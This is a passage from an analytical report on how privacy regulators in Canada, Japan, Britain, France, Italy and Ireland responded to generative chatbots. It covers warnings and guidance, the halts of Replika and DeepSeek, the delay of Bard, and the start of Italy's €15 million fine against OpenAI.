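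Teresa Scassa, a Canadian privacy law scholar, criticised the federal reasoning on the day it appeared, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (Scassa, 2026). She argued that Dufresne had stretched implied consent as a substitute for legitimate interest, which PIPEDA lacks. She blamed the outdated statute more than the commissioner, and saw practical value in a negotiated result that probably avoided litigation. Her criticism is fair, because Dufresne balanced OpenAI's safeguards against the remaining risk, much as the European test would require, but had to describe the result as consent by people who may never have heard of the company.

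Scassa also noted that Quebec, the only one of the four to have modernised its law recently, had been the least accommodating to OpenAI. New legislation would therefore not necessarily favour AI companies. Dufresne and Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, nevertheless called for reform.

### Three years of delay

The investigation took 37 months. By the time the authorities published their findings, OpenAI had retired both models they had examined. The authorities had not tested any of the models Canadians were then using, and they relied on OpenAI's description of the new safeguards to judge whether its current practices were acceptable.

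The delay also helped OpenAI's legal position. Dufresne accepted implied consent partly because the public had become familiar with generative AI, which happened during three years in which OpenAI ran ChatGPT in breach of PIPEDA. Public expectations do change, and he also required safeguards, but a company could still reasonably conclude that a product launched without valid consent may become lawful once enough people have used it.

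The longer Canadian investigation got further into OpenAI's practices than the Garante had in its four-week halt. Italy's conditions produced notices, forms and age checks, but did not change what went into the models. The filter does change what goes into them, if it works as OpenAI described, and is by far the most substantial measure on the Canadian list. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026) presents such measures as OpenAI's response to the investigation, though the inquiry may not have been the main cause of the filter. Apart from the filter, the negotiations produced mostly clearer notices, better data exports and internal controls, which should not have taken three years.

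Some of that time was probably unavoidable, because four authorities had to agree on a text under four different laws, and OpenAI's refusal to open its systems forced them to work through correspondence. But sixteen months passed between the end of their tests and OpenAI's reply to the preliminary report, and the authorities could have dealt with simpler faults along the way. For example, investigators noticed in the spring of 2024, soon after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts, that these users were given notice late. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to fix this by August, more than two years after investigators first noticed it.

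## Warning and advising in Japan, Britain and France

Regulators in Japan, Britain and France also responded to ChatGPT in 2023, but none of them ordered OpenAI to do anything. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company a warning. Britain's ICO published questions for all developers, and later threatened to stop Snap's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology. France's CNIL opened an inquiry and then spent two years writing guidance. These methods take fewer resources than Canada's joint investigation and cause less disruption than Italy's halt, but companies can ignore them more easily.

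### Japan's notice to OpenAI

The Japanese commission sent its notice to OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC on 1 June 2023 and published a summary the next day. The summary, in 個人情報保護委員会's *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), is little more than a page long and deals mainly with sensitive personal information, a category in Japanese law that includes a person's beliefs, medical history and criminal record. A business normally needs the person's consent to acquire such information. The commission told OpenAI not to acquire it without consent, whether it concerned users or anyone else.

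For text that OpenAI collects to train its models, the commission asked for four steps:

1. Take the necessary measures to keep sensitive information out of the text it collects.
2. After collection, reduce any sensitive information that got in, as far and as soon as possible.
3. If some still turns up, delete it or make the person unidentifiable. OpenAI should do this as soon as possible, and before turning the text into a training dataset.
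4. Stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or third party when the person concerned or the commission asks, unless OpenAI has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The commission also told OpenAI not to handle sensitive information in a user's prompts without a legitimate reason if that user had opted out of training. OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese, to users and non-users, why it used their personal information.

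The four steps are in a sensible order, but they are hard to reconcile with the ban that comes before them. The commission prohibited acquiring sensitive information without consent, then described what to do with the sensitive information that OpenAI would inevitably acquire. Yoichiro Itakura, a Japanese privacy lawyer, noticed this and told the news service MLex that the commission had separated "collecting" data from "acquiring" it, which seemed lenient by its own earlier rules (Sakamaki, 2023, *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*). The commission said it was balancing people's rights against the public benefits of new technology, such as higher productivity and better education.

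Other experts criticised the notice for its narrow focus. Ryoji Mori, also a privacy lawyer, did not understand why it focused on machine learning and did not cover personal data in prompts and answers more generally. Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor, warned that the focus on sensitive information might lead to over-regulating websites in general, including search engines, and obscure the issues specific to AI. Itakura pointed out that online search had raised the same problem long before and that the commission had left it unresolved. Miyashita's criticism seems right, since the notice would apply almost as well to a search engine and contained nothing about false statements, one of the Garante's main complaints.

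### Where guidance stands in Japanese law

The commission used its power to give guidance under Article 147 of Japan's privacy law. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), places this below three stronger measures:

| Measure | What the commission must establish | If the company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance or advice (Article 147) | That guidance is necessary to apply the law | No direct penalty |
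| Recommendation (Article 148(1)) | A violation, and a need to protect people's rights | The commission may consider an order |
| Order (Article 148(2)) | That the company ignored a recommendation without good reason, and that serious harm to people's rights is imminent | Up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million; the commission may announce the breach |
| Urgent order (Article 148(3)) | A violation that is already causing serious harm, and a need for urgent measures | The same |

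A company that breaks an order can be fined more, up to ¥100 million (about $700,000 in mid-2023), but that is still small for a company with billions of dollars in investment.

The commission could not have started with a recommendation, because it had not confirmed any specific violation, according to The Japan Times (2023). It could have first demanded documents from OpenAI under Article 146, but that would have taken longer. Guidance is also easier to use with foreign companies because it does not have to be formally served. The commission must formally serve a recommendation, an order or a demand for documents, which may mean going through the other country's authorities. If they have not confirmed delivery after six months, the commission can post a notice on its own board and wait another six weeks.

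However, the commission had little power to enforce its guidance. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, said in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the conditions for an order were so strict that the commission had hardly ever issued one. It had issued a single urgent order in some 20 years. Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the law did not provide for administrative fines either. OpenAI's lawyers would have known that the commission was unlikely to go much further, even though it reserved the right to act again.

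The commission's decision to publish its guidance surprised Daisuke Tatsuno, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Tokyo. Publicity probably mattered more to OpenAI than the legal threat. Sam Altman had chosen Tokyo as the first stop on his tour to meet governments that April, and Japan was the third-largest source of traffic to OpenAI's website, according to NDTV's *Japan Privacy Watchdog Warns ChatGPT Maker Over Sensitive Data Collection*. It is hard to tell whether the warning led OpenAI to do anything.

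### What followed the Japanese notice

The published summary contains no deadline and no request for a report, and OpenAI does not appear to have replied in public. A few of OpenAI's later measures resemble the commission's demands. It now has a privacy policy in Japanese, but also in many other languages. Websites have been able to block its crawler, GPTBot, since August 2023. This falls short of the fourth step, which was meant to help people whose illness or conviction appears on a site, because they often have no control over the site.

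The name-masking filter that OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators comes closest, since it does much of what the third step required. But OpenAI presented it in reply to Canadian recommendations, and there is no evidence that the Japanese notice prompted it.

Japan then changed the rule itself. *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AIを徹底解説* (2026), by four Japanese lawyers including 渡邉 and 越田, explains the problem with the old one. A developer that crawls billions of pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them for consent, and often cannot tell whether the person concerned put the information online. In the lawyers' view, the 2023 notice nominally applied existing law but was somewhat like an extra-legal measure, and it left unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully collect the text at all.

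On 10 July 2026 the upper house of Japan's parliament gave final approval to a revision of the law, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The revision lets a company collect sensitive information that is already public, without consent, in order to extract general patterns from large amounts of data. The four lawyers expect this purpose to include pre-training. The exception probably does not cover adapting a model to one person's tastes or history. The company must publish its name and what it is doing, keep that notice up to date for as long as it handles the data, and not use the data for anything else.

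The revision also lets the commission recover a company's profits from serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people, and loosens the conditions for issuing an order. The commission will therefore have real sanctions for the first time, but the law will allow much of what it warned OpenAI about in 2023. Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026) gave Japan's competitiveness in AI as the reason for the exception. Parliament was entitled to make this choice, which is arguably better than keeping a rule that no developer could follow, but it hardly suggests that the notice had brought the industry into line.

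### The G7 statement

The notice came three weeks before the commission hosted a meeting of privacy regulators from the G7 countries and the EU. Sakamaki found that Japanese experts agreed on one point: the commission probably wanted to show its guests that it was not ignoring the problem. On 21 June 2023 the regulators issued a joint *Statement on Generative AI* (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2023).

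The regulators said that existing law already applied to generative AI. They said a company needs legal authority to use personal data in training, in conversations and in the model's answers. It should also protect its models against attacks that extract training data, keep personal information accurate, and give people a way to see, correct and erase the data about them. The regulators asked developers to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment. They did not accuse any company by name of failing to do these things, and they set no deadlines.

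The Italian case is the only enforcement action that the statement describes in any detail. The regulators recalled that the Garante had lifted its suspension after improvements in transparency and individual rights, then recommended close communication between companies and regulators. The case is an odd example for a document that imposes no obligations, because OpenAI had made those improvements to get its Italian users back. Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the Garante's vice-president, also spoke of constructive dialogue with OpenAI at a symposium the next day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023). The first meeting in that dialogue took place six days after the Garante ordered the suspension.

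The statement still helped somewhat, because regulators with very different laws had agreed on one list of problems, which made it harder for a developer to dismiss the Italian complaints as a local matter. John Edwards, Britain's Information Commissioner, told the symposium that regulators did not want to miss their chance to act, as they had with social media and online advertising.

### Britain's questions and the Snap case

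The ICO had acted before the Japanese commission, but even more mildly. On 3 April 2023 it put eight questions to everyone who developed or used generative AI, and nobody had to answer. The questions covered the legal basis for using personal data, who the controller was, whether the organisation had assessed the risks, and how it would handle transparency, security, data minimisation, people's rights and automated decisions. On 15 June the ICO announced that it would check on businesses, as Inside Privacy's *UK and G7 privacy authorities warn of privacy risks* reported.

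By then it was already questioning Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat. Snap had launched a chatbot, My AI, for paying subscribers on 27 February and for all British users on 19 April. My AI sends each question to OpenAI's model, along with some of the user's earlier questions, the user's city if they share their location, and whether they are under 18. In April 2023 about 13% of its monthly users in Britain were aged 13 to 17.

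The dispute concerned Snap's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records each request and what Snap did in response:

| Date (2023) | What the ICO did | What Snap did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | Met Snap, then informally asked for its answers to the eight questions | Later said it would rather answer these than share its assessment |
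| 17 May | Informally asked for the assessment | Declined to share it "at this stage" |
| 19 May | Demanded every version in a formal information notice | Sent the latest version on 26 May, three older ones with redactions on 31 May, and unredacted copies on 5 June |
| 23 June | Opened an investigation and issued a second information notice | Replied in July |
| 6 October | Issued a preliminary enforcement notice | Sent written objections on 3 November and a new assessment on 22 November |

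With the preliminary notice, the ICO threatened to stop My AI in Britain, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Under the proposed order, Snap would have had to stop using British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised assessment met the law. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly described what it did with people's data, considered how generative AI differed from its other features, or dealt adequately with advertising to teenagers. Snap had also removed an in-app warning against sharing sensitive information without explaining why.

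Edwards publicly called this a "worrying failure". Snap replied that My AI had gone through a robust legal and privacy review, according to The Independent. It still wrote a new assessment, its fifth, 47 days after the notice. This version described the processing in much more detail and considered the particular risks to users aged 13 to 17. In February 2024 Snap also told the ICO that it had changed its privacy policy, its notice to first-time My AI users and its Family Centre tools for parents.

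On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's fifth assessment complied with the law and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It judged compliance only as of 22 November 2023. It did not decide whether Snap had broken the law by launching My AI with a poor assessment, or examine the rest of My AI's use of personal data.

All four earlier versions of Snap's risk assessment had rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and marked it as "accepted". By law, a company that reaches that conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data. Snap said that it had judged the risk to be medium, that someone had recorded this wrongly, and that nobody had noticed the mistake as it passed from one version to the next. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. If so, nobody at Snap had read the most important line of the document very carefully. The ICO was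 generous in accepting the explanation, though it remarked on the contrast with the "rigorous" process Snap claimed to have followed.

Stephen Almond of the ICO called the Snap case a "warning shot for industry" in ICO (2024). Slaughter and May, a British law firm, took the outcome as a sign that the ICO was keeping its promise to support innovation in *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*. Both descriptions fit, because Snap took the privacy of My AI more seriously after the ICO threatened it, but was not penalised for launching the product before it did so.

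The preliminary notice also avoided a weakness of the Italian order. The ICO told Snap what it proposed to do, gave it a chance to respond and left the service running in the meantime, so a mistake by the regulator would not have cut off British users. But this approach took time, and teenagers used My AI for more than seven months before the ICO issued the notice.

### Britain's consultation on training data

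The Snap case was about risk assessment and left open whether OpenAI could lawfully train on British people's data. The ICO took up that question in a general consultation in 2024. Between January and August it published draft positions on five subjects: the legal basis for copying text from the web, the purposes for which developers may use data, accuracy, people's rights, and who is the controller when one company builds on another's model.

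The ICO published its conclusions in December 2024. It kept its view that legitimate interest was the only legal basis realistically available for training AI models on web text. In January it had accepted that developers could probably not build these models without large-scale copying. After hearing that publishers could license personal data they had collected openly, it changed its position and said that developers must show why they needed to copy data from the web instead. It also criticised developers for not telling people enough about the data they collected.

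This was a real shift against the developers, and the ICO probably would not have made it without the consultation, because the shift relied on information from outside the regulator. But in its conclusions, the ICO did not tell any particular company to change anything. A developer that disagreed could keep training on web text and wait to see whether the ICO opened a case.

### France's complaints and guidance

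The CNIL began with the strongest grounds for acting on ChatGPT itself. It received five complaints that spring, the first two of which were described by the news agency AFP. Zoé Vilain, a lawyer, complained that ChatGPT had not asked her to accept any terms or privacy policy when she signed up. David Libeau, a developer, asked ChatGPT about himself and found that it made up websites and events he had supposedly created. Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, filed one of the later complaints.

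Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer, as Blocman reported. The CNIL is independent of the government, so his statement did not bind it. It had the same powers as the Garante and could have ordered a halt or required OpenAI to correct ChatGPT's answers about Libeau. It had announced no findings by 15 February 2024, when Ireland became the lead authority for OpenAI and the CNIL could no longer decide the cases alone.

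The CNIL put more effort into general rules. Its action plan of 16 May 2023 had four strands: understanding AI systems, guiding developers, supporting innovative companies, and auditing. The CNIL listed chatbots among the subjects it wanted to work on, but its planned audits focused on "augmented" cameras, which analyse what they film, and on the use of AI to fight fraud, according to Hogan Lovells' *French CNIL released an action plan for AI*. The CNIL also promised to follow up complaints with other European authorities.

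The CNIL then published guidance for developers in stages, with drafts in October 2023 and a first set of final recommendations in April 2024. In February 2025 it covered informing people and respecting their rights, and in June 2025 legitimate interest and web scraping. Much like the ICO, it concluded that a developer may rely on legitimate interest for web text if it takes enough precautions. The developer should decide in advance what kinds of data it needs, delete irrelevant sensitive data as soon as it finds any, and leave out sites that signal an objection, for example in the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The CNIL also suggested letting people object before training starts without giving a reason, which goes further than the right in Article 21 of the GDPR.

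On people's rights, the CNIL accepted that retraining a model to remove one person's data may be disproportionate, and that filtering its answers may be an acceptable alternative. OpenAI had been blocking answers in this way since its talks with the Garante. The recommendation was realistic, but on this point the CNIL came close to approving what the largest company in the market was already doing. A filter would have blocked answers about Libeau without correcting them.

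### Evidence of change by companies

The usual argument for warnings and advice is that they are fast, which is true of simple messages. The ICO published its questions four days after the Italian order, and Japan issued its warning after two months. But the ICO took 20 months from its first questions to settle the harder question of whether, and under what conditions, a developer may train on the public web, and the CNIL took more than two years. By then most of the large developers had trained several generations of models. Canada's investigation took 37 months, but it also examined what OpenAI did.

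Advice can reach more developers than an order. An order binds one company, whereas any developer who wants to avoid trouble can use the ICO's questions and the CNIL's recommendations. Regulators can also reach a developer through its customers. Alongside the notice to OpenAI, the Japanese commission warned businesses that typing personal data into a chatbot could break the law if the provider used it for anything beyond answering. It told them to check that the provider would not train on the data. National Law Review's *Japanese Privacy Regulator Cautioned Businesses Regarding Issues Relating to Generative AI Services* (2023) emphasised that this made the customers responsible. Developers have more reason to satisfy a Japanese company that must check this before buying a chatbot than a regulator that cannot fine them.

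That pressure probably helped make "we do not train on your data" a standard promise to business customers. But on 1 March 2023, before any of these regulators had acted, OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, presumably because businesses were already asking for this.

The best documented success for a cooperative approach is in children's online privacy rather than AI. Edwards told the Tokyo symposium that online services had made high privacy the default for children, given parents more control and blocked some advertising, mainly through collaboration after his office had audited them. These are the regulator's claims about its own work, though they concern settings that anyone can check. The ICO also had a statutory code on children's data and the power to fine, and in April 2023 it had fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Companies that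 cooperated with its audits knew they might otherwise be fined.

The Snap case shows this more precisely, because the ICO asked for the same document both informally and formally. Snap declined the informal request and answered the formal one within a week. After the ICO threatened to stop the service, Snap spent what the ICO called "considerable time and effort" on rewriting the document. Nothing comparable happened in Japan, where the commission rarely issued orders, or in France, where the CNIL had the powers but announced no finding while it could still use them on its own.

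One case is limited evidence, and informal contacts that work may leave no public record. Using formal powers may also lead companies to say less to regulators. Snap had itself asked for the first meeting with the ICO, in March 2023, and had put My AI on the draft agenda. It later faced two information notices, an investigation and a threatened halt. However, the ICO's lenient decision in 2024 gives other companies some reason to remain open.

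## Halting or delaying other chatbots

OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day of the Garante's order and met most of the conditions for returning within a month. Not all other developers were as responsive. The Garante had already halted the American companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, and it halted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. In June 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard. These three companies differed in how much they wanted European users and how easily a regulator could reach them, so their cases help show how much of what the Garante achieved with OpenAI was due to its method and how much to OpenAI's circumstances.

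### Replika

Luka, a company in San Francisco, runs Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka advertised it as a way to calm anxiety and lift people's mood. The basic service was free, but extras such as voice chats brought in about $2 million a month, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Replika's age rules were inconsistent. The two main app stores rated it for people over 17, Luka's terms of service allowed teenagers aged 13 and over with a parent's permission, and the sign-up page asked only for a name, an email address and a gender.

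The Garante acted after journalists reported on their own tests of Replika. It confirmed that the app did not block users who said they were children, and noted app store reviews complaining of sexual content. On 2 February 2023 its president, acting alone, signed an urgent order. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) stopped Luka, Replika's developer, from using the data of anyone in Italy and gave it 20 days to respond. The case for urgency was stronger than with ChatGPT, because the main evidence concerned a present danger to children and emotionally fragile adults.

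Luka blocked its app and website in Italy. On 31 March, the day OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, Luka asked the Garante to lift the halt and listed the changes it had made. It had added an age gate to every sign-up page and a "cooling-off period" to stop children who had been turned away from trying again with an earlier date of birth. It now described Replika as a service for adults only, and had closed sexual conversations to anyone who joined after 1 February. Since Luka had already blocked Italy, that last restriction can only have affected people elsewhere, so the halt may have changed the service well beyond Italy. But the cut-off was the day before the order, so Luka may already have been planning the change.

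The Garante dealt with Luka much more slowly than with OpenAI, which got its list of conditions within a week of asking. Luka asked again on 26 April, had a hearing on 31 May, and promised on 14 June that people in Italy would have no sexual conversations with Replika. On 22 June the board agreed to suspend the halt on six conditions, listed in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025). Four covered the privacy policy, the age gate, the cooling-off period and a simple way for users to exercise their rights. The other two required Luka to submit plans for keeping out minors and for letting users report inappropriate replies. By its own account, Luka had met most of these conditions in March, so the Garante gained fairly little from keeping Replika closed for another twelve weeks. ChatGPT's case probably moved faster because it had far more users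 and press attention.

Luka reported on 14 July 2023 that it had met all six conditions. It also claimed that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority its lead authority. The Garante nevertheless decided the case itself and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to the EDPB's English summary, the Garante confirmed the violations it had alleged in February 2023, including Luka's failure to identify a legal basis and its inadequate privacy policy.

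The Garante also found that Luka's new age checks were easy to defeat. A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one on the profile page and go on chatting. A child could also get around the cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and entering another email address, even one that did not exist. The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only when they gave an obvious sign of being underage, such as saying they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy.

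Garante staff could have found the first two faults in an afternoon by opening an account, but the regulator published them 21 months after Luka reported that it had complied. The halt had quickly led Luka to add the controls the Garante asked for, but nobody seems to have checked that they worked. The Garante left Luka's legal basis for training its model to a separate inquiry, which it announced with the fine. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

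The example had little effect on Luka's competitors either. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American operator of Character.AI, €158,000, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). Character.AI lets users, including minors, chat with invented characters. The Garante criticised its age checks and safeguards for minors, and found that the company was late to assess the risks and to appoint an EU representative.

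### Google Bard

Google released Bard, a competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. By June it was available in 180 countries, including the United States and Britain but no member of the EU (Brinkmann, 2023, *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*). Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission was its lead authority. That month, Google told the regulator that it intended to launch Bard in the EU within days.

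The Commission did not issue an order. Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said publicly that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, as Silicon Republic reported. The Commission asked Google for a detailed assessment and answers to further questions, according to The Decoder's *Bard*. It did not estimate when it would finish its examination, according to Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns*.

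Google postponed the launch and opened Bard to people in the EU a month later, on 13 July. The Commission said Google had first made several changes, "in particular increased transparency and changes to controls for users", according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Google would tell users how it used their data and let them opt out of some uses. OpenAI had made similar changes for the Garante in April, so Google may have been planning some of them anyway.

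Google was also responsible for part of the delay. Neowin's *Google Bard's EU launch gets delayed due to privacy issues* pointed out that Google did not mention it was leaving out the EU when it announced in May that Bard would launch "worldwide". Bard had been open elsewhere for almost three months before Doyle spoke. The Irish regulator was therefore responsible for one month of the delay and probably for some of the privacy controls.

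Even so, the Commission achieved a lot without using a formal power, mostly because of the timing. A company must complete an impact assessment before any high-risk use of data, so a regulator need only ask for that document, and a company that launches without it breaks the law on the first day. Google was also losing potential customers to ChatGPT every week, while the Commission was under no such pressure. Because no one in the EU lost a tool they already relied on, the Commission did not face the complaints about proportionality that followed the Italian halt.

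Once a chatbot has launched, the company can keep its users while it replies to the regulator, which has to prove a violation and defend any order as proportionate. Google had already launched Bard in Britain when the ICO (2023) wrote to it on 15 June 2023, two days after news of the Irish objection broke. The ICO asked for any impact assessments of Bard and of PaLM 2, the model behind it.

The Irish Commission later had the same problem when it opened an inquiry in September 2024 into whether Google had properly assessed the risks of PaLM 2 before developing it. By then Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, according to GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models*. The Commission's questions in 2023 had led to better controls for Bard's users but had not settled how Google trained the model.

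This kind of leverage depends on the company telling the regulator about its plans, because the GDPR has no general licensing system for new products. Google had a lead authority and a long relationship with it, while OpenAI had neither when it released ChatGPT. An informal delay is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the regulator does not have to publish its reasons or issue a decision that the company can appeal.

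### DeepSeek

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek had no office outside China. People in Italy could use its web chatbot from November 2023, and it released a mobile app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Later that month its R1 model made the company famous, and the app replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store.

This time the Garante began with questions, asking DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected, from which sources, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *IA*, 2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

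On 30 January 2025 the full board of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, ordered DeepSeek to stop using the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* records that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante found that DeepSeek had not cooperated, had an inadequate privacy policy that was available only in English, stored data in China without proper safeguards and had not appointed an EU representative. It imposed a definitive limitation, although its inquiry had only just begun. It set no conditions for lifting the ban, whereas it had set them for OpenAI within two weeks and eventually for Luka.

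The Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy, but gave little evidence. An accessible website is not enough by itself. A better argument was that DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian app stores until the day before. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) made the case more carefully in June, pointing out that DeepSeek's app had a German description in both stores and worked in German.

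DeepSeek removed the app before the Garante issued the order, so it was responding to the information request or to the publicity. The order had less visible effect. According to CADE Project's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns*, people in Italy who had already downloaded the app reported that it still worked, and the website still worked too. Unlike OpenAI and Luka, DeepSeek did not block Italian connections.

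DeepSeek did make some changes for Europe as a whole. On 14 February it added a section for European users to its privacy policy, which had previously not mentioned where it stored data (IAPP, *DeepSeek and the China data question*). In late May, almost four months after the Italian order, it appointed an EU representative. By then many other authorities had opened inquiries, including those of France, Greece and the Netherlands (Christakis and Raj 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*), so the Italian order was only one of several possible causes of these changes.

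On 6 May, Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek to either remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal requirements for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This gave the regulator a way to act against a company with no European office, but the two American companies had to decide whether to block the app, and the report did not affect DeepSeek's website.

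Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, had more success with a much smaller demand. In April 2025 it opened a case alleging that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. It tried to notify DeepSeek and got no reply, so in June it published the notice in its bulletin. DeepSeek then hired lawyers in Milan and attended a hearing in September. In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), it offered to translate its terms into Italian, show a permanent warning below the chat box, train its staff in Italian consumer law and work on reducing false answers.

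AGCM (2025) accepted the package on 16 December and called the Italian version the site's first national customisation. By early January the Italian site carried a longer warning than the English one, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The AGCM can fine the company up to €10 million if it breaks its promises. But PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) noted that DeepSeek has to report only what it has done to reduce false answers, and need not prove that they have become rarer.

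The competition case is also the best evidence that the privacy ban did not end access. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials exchanged greetings with DeepSeek's chatbot in Italian and put its reply on file. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek using the data of people in Italy was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj, while AGCM was negotiating what the company should display to those same people. In April 2026, AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* that the warnings were in place.

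### When a halt works

A halt works if the company stops as ordered and then changes its practices to return. This happened with ChatGPT and Replika but not with DeepSeek, although Replika's changes were partly superficial. Bard was delayed before launch rather than halted, but its case shows the same pressures on a company. The table compares the cases on four conditions that could explain why the outcomes differed.

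| Condition | ChatGPT | Replika | Bard | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company wants the market | Yes | Yes; it asked twice to return | Yes; it was about to launch | It denied this in January 2025, then adapted its site for Italy |
| It expects other countries to follow | Yes; Germany had said it could | Possibly | Ireland's view counted across the EU | Many opened inquiries |
| It can comply at bearable cost | Yes, for the April conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes for warnings; doubtful for data stored in China |
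| The regulator can reach it through app stores or a local office | Neither | App stores | Dublin headquarters | App stores, but not the website |
| Result | Stopped, then changed | Stopped, then changed | Changed before launch | Removed the app, but the website stayed open |

Four cases are enough to show that some conditions matter more than others, but they cannot prove much, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a company that wants European customers is also likely to open an office there.

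A regulator's leverage seems to depend most on whether the company wants access to its market. OpenAI, Luka and Google all did what the regulator wanted in order to reach users. DeepSeek, the only company that said it had no plans for Italy, kept its website open and ignored the ban. It did not need Italy to grow. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's estimates that it had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia. They argue that a company can grow very large while treating Western countries as optional.

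In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek cooperated with the privacy regulator and restored its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement. This alone is unconvincing, because the Garante had already halted two chatbots and had announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI the month before its DeepSeek order. Their other explanations, that DeepSeek had more to gain in South Korea and was more accountable there, are more plausible. The Korean regulator also stayed in regular contact with the company, whereas the Garante's order did not list steps that would end the ban.

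DeepSeek treated two Italian authorities so differently because complying with one cost much less than complying with the other. A translation and a banner cost very little. To satisfy the privacy regulators, DeepSeek would have had to protect European data from the Chinese authorities, which the Berlin commissioner said have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies. Storing the data in Europe might have achieved this, but it would have been expensive for a free service and might not have been enough. Luka's new age gate cost little, which may be one reason it worked so badly.

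The threat of action by other countries probably helped regulators against OpenAI, but the other cases do not show that it was generally necessary or sufficient. Luka blocked users in Italy when only the Garante had acted, although a consultant at Alvarez & Marsal said other European regulators were probably considering action against companies like Luka, according to *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Many countries followed Italy in acting against DeepSeek, but the company still did not block Italian users. One regulator was enough to delay Bard, because Google's lead authority could hold up a launch across the EU.

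App stores and local offices matter mainly when a company does not want to cooperate. In March 2023 OpenAI had no European office and ChatGPT had no mobile app, yet OpenAI obeyed the Garante at once. App stores were the only practical means of pressure on DeepSeek, and an incomplete one. Removing an app from a store stops new users from downloading it there but does not affect the website or copies already on phones. DeepSeek also publishes its models for others to download, and neither Apple nor the Garante can recall those copies.

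## Fining the company and defending the fine in court

ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April 2023, so the Garante could no longer pressure OpenAI by keeping the service closed. The regulator turned to a fine to punish the company for its conduct before the halt and its handling of the information campaign afterwards. It brought charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision.

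### The charges and the ceilings

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. A company that neglects its organisational duties, for example by not reporting a data breach, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The ceiling rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the law's basic principles, violating people's rights or disobeying a regulator's order.

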